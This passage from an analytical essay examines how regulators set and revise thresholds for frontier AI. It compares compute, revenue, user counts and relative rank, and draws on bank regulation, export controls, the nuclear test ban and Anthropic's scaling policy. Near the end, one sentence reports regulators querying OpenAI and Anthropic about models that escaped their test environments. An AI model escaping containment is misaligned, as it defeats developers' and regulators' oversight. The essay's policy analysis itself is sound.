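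Spending is also hard to measure exactly. Suppose a company spends $1.1 billion, including $150 million on engineers who divide their time between research and an ordinary phone app. Its accountants could defend a total on either side of the threshold. A developer might also split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

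Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that a small company can build a dangerous model. A firm with thirty employees, for instance, could train a specialised biological tool and stay well below any of these financial thresholds. They argue that even if dangerous abilities spread, the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer to how the law should regulate everyone else.

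### What happened to the banks' threshold

American banking law shows how far a size threshold can move. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules should still apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Prices rose by about 15 per cent in those eight years, so inflation explains little of the fivefold increase. Supporters of the change argued that the old threshold burdened regional banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system.

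Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. The government considered the danger to other banks serious enough to protect all the bank's depositors, even those with deposits above the insurance limit. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, its own supervisors and the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. The failure shows that legislators can move a threshold a long way and still be wrong about which companies are too small to matter. A threshold of $50 billion was not necessarily right, though, since one of $100 billion would also have covered the bank.

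A similar increase would raise the American states' revenue threshold from $500 million to $2.5 billion. Companies with revenue between the two figures would have an obvious reason to ask for it, whether or not their models had become any safer.

### Counting users

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates websites and apps that carry other people's content, sets a threshold whose derivation is public. A platform counts as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU use it in an average month. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union quotes the recital that explains this number as equivalent to 10 per cent of the EU's population. The Act provides for adjusting the number if the population changes enough, so that it stays at about a tenth.

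This is a better explanation than anyone has given for 10^25 FLOP, but it justifies the 45 million threshold only if one already accepts a tenth as the right fraction. Legislators could have chosen a twentieth and derived 22.5 million the same way.

The AI Act gives reach a smaller role. The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, and these include the number of registered end-users. The Act also presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It gives no similar derivation for the 10,000 figure.

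Even a well-explained threshold is hard to apply when people disagree about what to count. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it a platform under the Digital Services Act. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them should count, a figure it based on the value of the goods that outside companies sold. The Commission designated the site as very large, and Zalando sued.

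Zalando lost its appeal in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), the relevant number was how many people had been exposed to outside sellers' information, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando and outside sellers shared a single page for some products, and customers learned who was selling only after choosing a size. Zalando could not show which visitors had seen only its own goods, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million. The burden of proof therefore decided the case, because the Commission's count was far above the threshold and Zalando's was far below it.

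The Commission had the power to publish an official method for counting users but had not done so. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that the law was clear enough without one and left each company to choose a reliable method. Different companies' figures are therefore not necessarily comparable, as the law firm A&L Goodbody notes in *Zalando v Commission* (2025). The threshold has a clear origin but is not measured very objectively. Zalando appealed that November, and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Zalando to argue EU court used 'flawed definition' in DSA ruling* that it would challenge the definition used to count users. The higher court does not seem to have ruled yet.

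Zalando also objected that a count of users doesn't identify dangerous platforms. Amazon argued similarly in its own case that illegal goods are more common on small marketplaces. The General Court replied that a large marketplace can expose far more people to them. For example, if one visitor in 1,000 sees a dangerous product on a site with 50 million users, 50,000 people see one. A site with 5 million users would need a rate ten times as high to expose as many. Amazon could still be right if the rate on small sites is more than ten times as high, but the judges did not have to settle this. They asked only whether the distinction was "arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate", and found that it was not.

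A threshold based on reach, or the number of users, suits some dangers from AI. If a model gives bad medical advice, or a flaw in it disables every business that depends on it, the harm grows with the number of users. Reach works badly for engineered pathogens, because one capable user may be enough. Regulators also can't use it to identify a dangerous model before release, when the model has no public users. Heim and Koessler reject reach as a first filter for this reason, although they think regulators could combine it with compute to catch the most widely used models. A company could also keep a powerful model for itself, perhaps to trade on financial markets, and never have outside users.

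It is also harder to count an AI model's users than a shop's customers. A bank might use a model to answer questions from 5 million customers but appear in the developer's records as a single business. If a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, it may not know how many people are running the model.

### Ranking models against each other

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This sets the line by rank, so the ability required rises whenever the best models improve. The 10^25 figure does not rise with it, so as training runs grow, it covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced.

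Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how many. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of estimates of 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one counting three times as much. They assigned 40 per cent of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among large and small models in roughly the proportions that developers used from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

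| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of about 3 of the largest, new that year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
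| Within a factor of 10 of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within a factor of about 32 of the largest, new that year | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

The first three rows count every model released so far, while the last three count only one year's new models. To compare them, we can subtract each year's median total from the next year's. The European threshold would cover about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028, and the American one would cover about 17 and 34. A threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would cover about 15 in both years.

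The forecast of 165 models is too rough for an agency to base its staffing on that exact number. Kumar and Manning checked their forecast against the numbers of models from 2020 to 2023, and every true number fell within their intervals. But they built the forecast with data from the same years, so this is a weak test. Their database also omits obscure models, which makes the medians too low, especially for models far behind the largest. On the other hand, some of the models they count will be available only in China and so fall outside European and American law. Still, even the low end of the interval, 103, is more than three times the roughly 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025.

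Every three months, a regulator could set a relative threshold at a tenth of the size of the largest training run so far. Developers would then know the threshold before they start training, which they would not if it changed with every release.

Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run. If that run is 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 is above it. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold will exceed 2 × 10^26 after six months. If only models above the current threshold have duties, the company that released the model can then stop testing and reporting on it, even though the model can help a criminal as much as before.

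Regulators could instead let each model keep the duties it had when it was released. But the number of regulated models would then grow, reaching 60 after four years on Kumar and Manning's medians unless developers withdrew some. A company that released an equally capable model a year later would also have no duties, so regulators would treat two equally dangerous models differently because of their release dates.

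Kumar and Manning say that the choice depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models. The second view has some merit, because the newest models are the least understood and defenders have had the least time to prepare for them. An agency with enough experts to examine fifteen models properly may also do more good than one that examines 48 badly. But a ranking would pick out about fifteen models whether none or a hundred were dangerous. Growth hormone rules based on the shortest 1 per cent of children have the same weakness.

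A rank also makes one company's duties depend on what its rivals do. If the largest run is 10^27 and one developer trains a model with 10^28, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^27 at the next review. Most of the other developers may then escape regulation, even though their models haven't changed. If the largest model is secret, the regulator may not know where to set the threshold.

### Using several criteria together

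Each of these thresholds misses different models. Suppose the largest training run is 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and consider five imaginary models:

| Model | Above 10^26 FLOP | Developer's revenue above $500 million | Research spending above $1 billion | 45 million users | Within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader's newest model, 3 × 10^27 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
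| Unreleased model from a rich start-up with no sales, 10^27 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large company's popular small chatbot, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medium-sized company's older model, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Small firm's specialised biology tool, 10^24 FLOP | No | No | No | No | No |

California's heavier tier requires both of its criteria to be met, so it covers only the first of these models. If either criterion were enough, it would cover the first four. No combination of these five criteria covers the biology tool, so regulators would have to find it by testing what it can do.

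Joining two criteria with "or" misses fewer dangerous models than joining them with "and", but raises more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and each criterion catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly catches 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If the criteria make their errors independently, "or" misses 0.4 dangerous models on average and raises about 17 false alarms, while "and" misses 3.6 and raises about one. "Or" is then better only if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. In practice the errors overlap, because the companies with the most revenue also tend to train the largest models and have the most users. A second criterion therefore changes less than this calculation suggests.

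A developer can still check for itself whether it meets a rule that joins two numbers with "and" or "or", although each number adds disputes about how to count it. A list of criteria for officials to weigh is much less clear. Annex XIII has seven criteria, including the number of parameters, training data, benchmark results, compute and users, but it doesn't say how much each one counts. A developer therefore can't tell whether having many users makes up for modest capabilities.

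When the Commission drafted the Digital Services Act, it considered adding qualitative criteria, such as a platform's effect on society. According to the General Court, it decided against them because judging each platform individually would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. Amazon argued that there were so few very large platforms that the extra work would have been reasonable. The same could be said of the most advanced AI models, at least while there are only fifteen of them a year. The AI Act combines a numerical threshold with individual designation, so developers below 10^25 FLOP can usually predict how they'll be treated but can't be certain that the Commission won't designate one of their models.

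## Can a fair procedure make a disputed threshold acceptable?

A developer whose model was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP cannot know whether the Commission will designate it, but may accept the decision if it thinks the Commission decides fairly. Daniels and Sabin hoped that a fair procedure could make health care decisions acceptable in the same way. Their criterion for what society owes patients, normal functioning, did not settle which needs to meet first when money is short. Suppose a hospital can afford either a heart transplant that gives one patient ten more years or hip replacements that let 30 people walk without pain. People may agree that health care should protect opportunity and still disagree about which to fund. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* quotes Daniels's conclusion that, without agreement on principles, we need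 a fair process to make such decisions legitimate.

He and Sabin called their process *accountability for reasonableness*. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, describes its four conditions:

1. **Publicity.** Decision-makers publish their decisions and their reasons.
2. **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people, who want terms they can justify to each other, can agree are relevant.
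3. **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can change it in response.
4. **Enforcement.** Someone makes sure that the decision-makers meet the first three conditions.

Under the relevance condition, a company cannot expect others to accept "this number would cost us money" as a reason to raise an AI threshold. It could argue that the number burdens hundreds of harmless models and catches hardly any dangerous ones. But critics could reply with an equally relevant argument about the dangerous models, and the condition provides no way to weigh the two. According to the Ugandan study, relevance narrows controversy without eliminating it.

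### Can a fair process choose a bad line?

Legislators could publish their reasons, hear from everyone and allow appeals, but still set the threshold at 10^28 FLOP because they misunderstood the evidence. Dangerous models would then escape regulation, and the fair procedure would not make that acceptable to the people those models harmed.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes a fair lottery from a criminal trial. Whoever wins a fair lottery is the rightful winner, because there is no other standard for who should have won. A trial does have another standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so even a perfectly fair trial can convict an innocent person.

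Choosing an AI threshold resembles both. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is a fact that no hearing can change. But within the range where the exact number is arbitrary, a fair procedure is all anyone can reasonably ask for. Such a procedure could settle the choice between 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26, but it could not justify 10^28.

Daniels and Sabin also expected open procedures to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, their framework assumes that people find it easier to agree on fair processes than on principles. There is less evidence on whether such processes lead to better decisions. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 evaluations of how health services set priorities. Eleven judged only the procedure, two only its consequences, and three both.

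### Who can contest the European threshold?

The European procedure begins with the developer, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the criterion for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The developer may argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

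If a model crossed 10^25 only because its developer merged two smaller ones, for example, the developer might show that it is hardly more capable than either of them. But developers usually know before the main training run begins that they will cross 10^25. If they notify the Commission then, they have no finished model to test and can offer only forecasts, although under the Act their arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated".

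The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish the arguments that it accepted or rejected. A developer therefore cannot learn from an earlier case involving a similar model, and outsiders cannot check whether the Commission treated the two cases alike. Both this gap and the lack of an official explanation for the 10^25 threshold fall short of the publicity condition.

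The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The model's developer may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer who thinks the original decision was wrong has to go to court, as Amazon and Zalando did to challenge their designations under the Digital Services Act.

These rights of appeal protect only against false alarms. A company can contest its classification, but Article 52 gives no similar right to a citizen who thinks the Commission has missed a dangerous model. *Who decides who goes first?*, a paper on allocating health care, points out that the choice of decision-maker can itself make a procedure more or less fair. If only companies can appeal, officials will hear many more arguments for removing duties than for adding them.

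The AI Act's scientific panel partly makes up for this. According to the European Commission, it has 60 independent experts, at most three from any one country, who serve renewable 24-month terms. Most work in universities, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, it can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts, according to the Commission's *Article 90* page. The implementing rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for an alert, which is 31 votes if all 60 members count. The Commission can then decide whether to investigate.

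The panel started late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own full powers began a year later. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so nobody could have issued an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

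### What officials have used so far

The European Commission can also change the 10^25 figure for everyone through a *delegated act*, a regulation it adopts under powers in the original law. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council then have three months, extendable to six, to block it. The Commission must amend the figure "when necessary", but it decides when a change is necessary.

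California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether they still fit the frontier of AI development, whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also consider the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. These considerations are relevant reasons in Daniels and Sabin's sense, and putting them in the statute makes it easier to criticise a recommendation that ignores them. But the department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass another law to change the 10^26 threshold.

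| Procedure | Who can start it | What it can change | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal, EU | The developer | One model's classification | No public case |
| Designation, EU | The Commission | One model's classification | Apparently none |
| Qualified alert, EU | A majority of the scientific panel | Nothing directly; the Commission may investigate | Apparently none |
| Delegated act, EU | The Commission | The 10^25 figure | Apparently none |
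| Yearly review, California | The Department of Technology | Nothing directly; the legislature receives recommendations | First report due by 1 January 2027 |

A developer may have made a rebuttal confidentially, so the lack of a public case does not prove that nobody has tried. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's 23 November meeting and mentions no alert. Members were still discussing the scope of their first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

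The Commission has been more active in supervising companies. On 29 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments, and the panel contributed questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. If the Commission can miss incidents at two of the world's most closely watched developers, it will have even more trouble noticing a dangerous model below the threshold, whose developer does not have to report incidents.

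### A computer limit that kept rising

The United States has already tried to give public reasons for a computing threshold. In the 1990s it required companies to get a licence before exporting powerful computers, which other countries could use to design weapons or break codes. The government measured the computers' speed in *MTOPS*, or millions of theoretical operations per second, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. In 1993 it raised its threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

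Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, developed a method for setting the next limit. They looked for two bounds:

- The lower bound was the performance below which governments could no longer control exports effectively, for example because too many companies sold such computers.
- The upper bound was the lowest performance that a sensitive use, such as weapons design, required.

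A limit between the lower and upper bounds would control sensitive computers without trying to control those that anyone could buy. A limit below the lower bound would burden exporters without any benefit, and one above the upper bound would leave sensitive computers uncontrolled.

According to a summary by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, Goodman and colleagues thought that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and would damage the credibility of the controls. They also found that national security programmes used computers at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more, so the two bounds already met at 7,000. President Clinton announced new limits in October 1995. According to a page at Georgia Tech, the study provided much of the basis for them. Civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia would need a licence for computers above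 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers there would need one above 2,000. The limit for a middle group of countries was 10,000.

This was a better explanation than any government has given for 10^25 or 10^26. It did not end the argument, but it made it more precise, because people who disliked the limit could say which bound they thought was wrong and why, and some did. GAO complained that the study had too little evidence that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, and that it had not assessed what the countries of concern could do with them. The record of a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing includes GAO's response to the study's authors and a reply from Goodman.

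The bounds moved over time. A lower bound that started at 7,000 MTOPS and doubled every 18 months would pass 10,000 in about nine months. Buyers could also link smaller machines together, so requiring a licence for large machines does little to stop someone who can buy fifty small ones. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts clusters of easily available workstations as high-performance computers.

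Goodman and Wolcott returned to the problem with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They identified three premises behind the controls: some important military problems require powerful computers, some hostile countries are capable of working on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. They asked whether these premises still held and what range of limits would satisfy them. The Commerce Department described the study as part of the periodic reassessment that Clinton had promised in 1993.

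The government raised the limit five times between 1999 and 2002:

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the group including China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit stayed the same for almost four years and then rose about 27-fold in two and a half. The delay was partly political, because some members of Congress thought the government had already relaxed the controls too much. In 1997 Congress required the president to wait 180 days after reporting a proposed increase, long enough for computers to become about a quarter faster if their speed doubles every 18 months. In 1999 the export rules treated Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as a supercomputer, so Apple ran an advertisement that showed it surrounded by tanks.

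Once the lower bound passed the upper one, no limit could satisfy both. The government mostly followed the lower bound. By 2002 a civilian buyer could import a computer with 19 times the 10,000 MTOPS at which Goodman and colleagues had found sensitive uses. Officials could still restrict sales by buyer and purpose, but the performance limit no longer protected those uses. The method still worked, in that officials could use it to tell when a performance limit had stopped making sense, but they kept revising the number.

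AI regulators could use the same method. The lower bound would be the smallest training run they can reliably detect, and the upper bound would be the smallest run that produces a dangerous ability. The upper bound would fall as training methods improved, and the lower bound would rise as chips got cheaper. Suppose that regulators can now detect runs above 10^24 FLOP and that this level rises by 40 per cent a year. Suppose also that a dangerous ability now needs 10^26 FLOP, and that this requirement falls by two-thirds a year. The bounds would meet in a little over three years, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody knows the real figures, but published estimates would at least help people judge how long a compute threshold might be worth having.

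### Leaving the verdict to experts

Instead of choosing a number, a legislature could ask experts to judge whether a model has crossed a line described in words. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tried something similar by contract. They agreed that some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI achieved *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board originally had the power to decide when this had happened, although OpenAI stood to gain from the decision.

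In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such claim. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

The panel removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the definition was still vague. Suppose AI systems outperform people in jobs that make up 40 per cent of employment but pay 55 per cent of all wages. They do "most" economically valuable work if the panel counts wages, but not if it counts jobs. The companies' announcement did not say who would choose the experts or how they should settle such questions, so the panel would have done badly on publicity and relevance. These omissions matter less in a private contract between two companies with good lawyers than they would in a law.

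In April 2026 the companies reportedly changed the agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030 whatever progress its technology made. If so, they replaced the panel's verdict with a fixed date for ending the payments, which requires no expert judgment. No panel seems to have ruled on a claim before that change.

Expert panels are more useful for questions of fact than for questions of value. If each of 60 experts has a 60 per cent chance of correctly recognising that a model deserves an alert, and they judge independently, a majority will recognise it about 93 per cent of the time. But experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. Voting can't resolve a disagreement about values. Experts at the American and European drug agencies voted in opposite directions on growth hormone partly because they disagreed about whether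 height was a benefit in itself.

### A formula, an expiry date or discretion?

Any numerical threshold for AI will go out of date, so legislators have to decide how it will change. They can tie it to a formula, let it expire, or have officials revise it.

A formula is the most predictable procedure, since developers can calculate next year's threshold themselves. It also leaves lobbyists little opportunity to influence the threshold after the law has passed. If Congress had indexed the $50 billion bank threshold to inflation in 2010, it would have reached about $58 billion by 2018, far below the $250 billion that Congress chose instead. Silicon Valley Bank would have remained well above the indexed threshold.

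But lobbyists can still fight over the formula when legislators write it, and for AI the choice of formula greatly affects the result. Suppose the EU had indexed its threshold from the end of 2023. If the index followed the growth of the largest training runs, at fourfold a year, the threshold would have risen to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP after three years. If it followed efficiency gains, at threefold a year, the threshold would have fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The first figure is about 1,700 times the second. Prices have an official index that most people accept, but nobody publishes one for the compute that a dangerous ability requires.

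The idea of such an index is not new. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and proposed indexing performance levels instead. An index might have spared American exporters the four-year wait. It would not have helped once the bounds crossed, because the formula would have kept producing thresholds that no longer had a justification.

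An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider the reason for a threshold. But developers don't know what will replace the threshold when it lapses, and opponents only have to block its renewal. Officials may also keep the threshold in force by other means after it expires. Congress let the Export Administration Act, the law behind the computer controls, lapse in 1994, and presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, still listed the Act's reauthorisation among the questions Congress might examine.

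Discretion lets officials respond to surprises, such as a small model with an unexpected ability. But it is the least predictable of the three and the most exposed to lobbying, because a company can ask for a change at any time. The Commission has this kind of discretion over the 10^25 threshold, and it can leave the number unchanged without explaining why. Its discretion would be easier to challenge if it had to publish a decision every year, with reasons for keeping or changing the number. California's review comes close to this, although the legislature can ignore the review's recommendations without explanation.

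If a threshold expires when officials fail to act, the duties attached to it end, so companies that dislike those duties gain from delay and have no reason to share what they know. A legislature could reverse this by making the threshold fall tenfold after two years unless officials publish a reasoned alternative. The largest developers, who know most about how training methods are improving, would then want to supply evidence for a better number. Lawyers call such a rule a *penalty default* because it puts pressure on the party with the most information. But if officials missed the deadline, the lower threshold would mainly burden smaller developers whose models had been below the old one, and they would have had the least evidence to offer.

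## Can competing companies and states agree on the same threshold?

A legislature can require a threshold to fall unless officials justify a better one, but no legislature has power over both American and Chinese developers. So companies and governments that want a shared threshold have to agree on one, although each would prefer a different one.

### Why rivals stop at a conspicuous line

Schelling (1980) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* why enemies who bargain often settle on a line with little merit of its own. Suppose two countries want to limit the largest AI training run, and both would accept any limit from 10^25 to 10^27 operations rather than have none. Each knows that the other would give way within that range, so neither can convincingly hold out for 3 × 10^25 or 4 × 10^26. They reach agreement only at a limit where each expects the other to stop conceding.

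Schelling argued that such expectations converge on points that stand out, perhaps because they are round numbers, have a precedent or differ in kind from the alternatives. Economists now call these *focal points*. A negotiator who demands 60 per cent and falls back to 50 can refuse to go lower and at least challenge the other side to name a better stopping point, but one who falls back to 49 will seem likely to keep conceding.

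A better-justified number may be harder to agree on. If experts calculated that the ideal limit was 1.37 × 10^26 operations, slightly different assumptions would give 1.2 or 1.6 × 10^26, and each country would ask its own experts to recalculate. The case for 10^26 is weaker, but it is a round number, so anyone who proposes a different one has to explain why negotiators should settle on something less obvious.

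Focal points depend on convention rather than natural boundaries. 10^26 looks round only because we count in tens. In powers of two, which computer scientists often use, the nearest round number is 2^86, or about 7.7 × 10^25. Focal points can also favour one side. Schelling mentions that governments considered many formulas for funding a wartime relief agency before settling on 1 per cent of national income, which was also what the United States wanted. A skilled negotiator can influence the result by choosing which quantity everyone discusses. Precedent also influences the result, and may help to explain why three state laws adopted 10^26 from a revoked executive order.

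Yes-or-no rules stand out even more than round numbers. The main powers did not use poison gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, and Schelling thought "no gas" was almost the only rule they could have agreed on without talking. A rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. By the same reasoning, rivals might find it easier to agree that no AI model may copy itself to outside computers without permission than to agree on a maximum model size.

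Schelling's evidence was only suggestive. He gave puzzles to small samples of people who could not communicate with each other, and argued by analogy that real negotiators behave similarly. His theory also applies only when both sides prefer some agreement to none. It helps predict where they will draw a line, but not whether they will keep to it.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union restricted nuclear tests first by location and later by size. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which was nearly a yes-or-no rule. They left out underground tests because, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resisted on-site inspections. In March 1974 the two governments agreed to limit the size of underground explosions but did not yet specify the maximum.

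In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), one of the negotiators recalls expecting a limit of 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. A limit that allowed a one-megaton test would have been hard to justify to other countries. His delegation left the number to the two leaders, and in July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty with a limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty supports Schelling only in part, since 150 is fairly round but a less obvious stopping place than 100.

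The two governments then spent more than a decade arguing about whether Soviet tests exceeded the limit. American scientists estimated the yield of a Soviet explosion from the seismic waves recorded by distant instruments. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that an explosion at a Soviet test site produced much stronger waves than an equal explosion in Nevada, because the rock beneath the two sites differed.

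Suppose that a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to an explosion's seismic magnitude, and that Soviet geology adds another 0.35. An analyst who ignored the geology would mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of

150 × 10^(0.35 / 0.75) ≈ 440 kilotons.

Evernden and Marsh concluded that such errors had led to false accusations of cheating. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* had stated as fact that the Soviet Union was violating the 150-kiloton limit. Both sides in this American debate judged compliance by that limit, but they reached opposite conclusions about whether the Soviet Union was complying.

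According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Reagan administration rejected the treaty because it did not trust the means of verification, and began negotiating new verification methods in 1987. It favoured CORRTEX, which *Test ban compliance* describes as the American alternative to remote seismology. Technicians bury a cable near the bomb and measure how quickly the shock wave crushes it. This requires access to the other country's test site, which the original methods did not. The treaty came into force in December 1990, more than sixteen years after the leaders signed it.

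Rivals who agree on an AI threshold could judge each other's models from outside, using estimates of training compute. They would learn more by testing the models themselves, but each would then have to let in a competitor's inspectors.

### Anthropic's attempt to build consensus

Anthropic hoped that one company could set a threshold that others would adopt. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 protects mainly against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what the models would be able to do.

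In its announcement of version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared the policy's original aims with the results.

| Aim in 2023 | Anthropic's account in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make the company build safeguards in time | Succeeded: it developed better filters to meet ASL-3 and switched them on in May 2025 |
| Encourage rivals to adopt similar policies | Succeeded: OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months |
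| Use the crossing of a threshold to build consensus about the danger | Mostly failed: it often could not tell whether a model had crossed |
| Coordinate with governments on safeguards too hard for one company | Not yet: governments have moved slowly and given priority to competitiveness |

Anthropic found that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It admits that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies to do the same.

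Ambiguous test results do little to help people agree on whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is, and a worried observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. If a test gives a result that is twice as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one, then by Bayes' rule their estimates should rise to about 2 and 67 per cent. If the result were a thousand times as likely from a dangerous model, their estimates should rise to 91 and 99.9 per cent. Anthropic had hoped for strong evidence of the second kind, but its tests gave results more like the weak evidence in the first case.

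Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help expert teams make new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of misuse. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay its own work until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading rivals have contained the risk, it promises to match them, and to delay until it can.

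Critics think these changes serve the company. Anthropic can now continue when a rival is close behind, and it judges for itself how close the rival is. Investors have valued it at $965 billion, so it has a lot to lose from a pause. The policy had also become less precise before 2026. In the first version, one trigger was a model passing at least half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could act autonomously. The October 2024 version replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. In May 2025, the month Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders.

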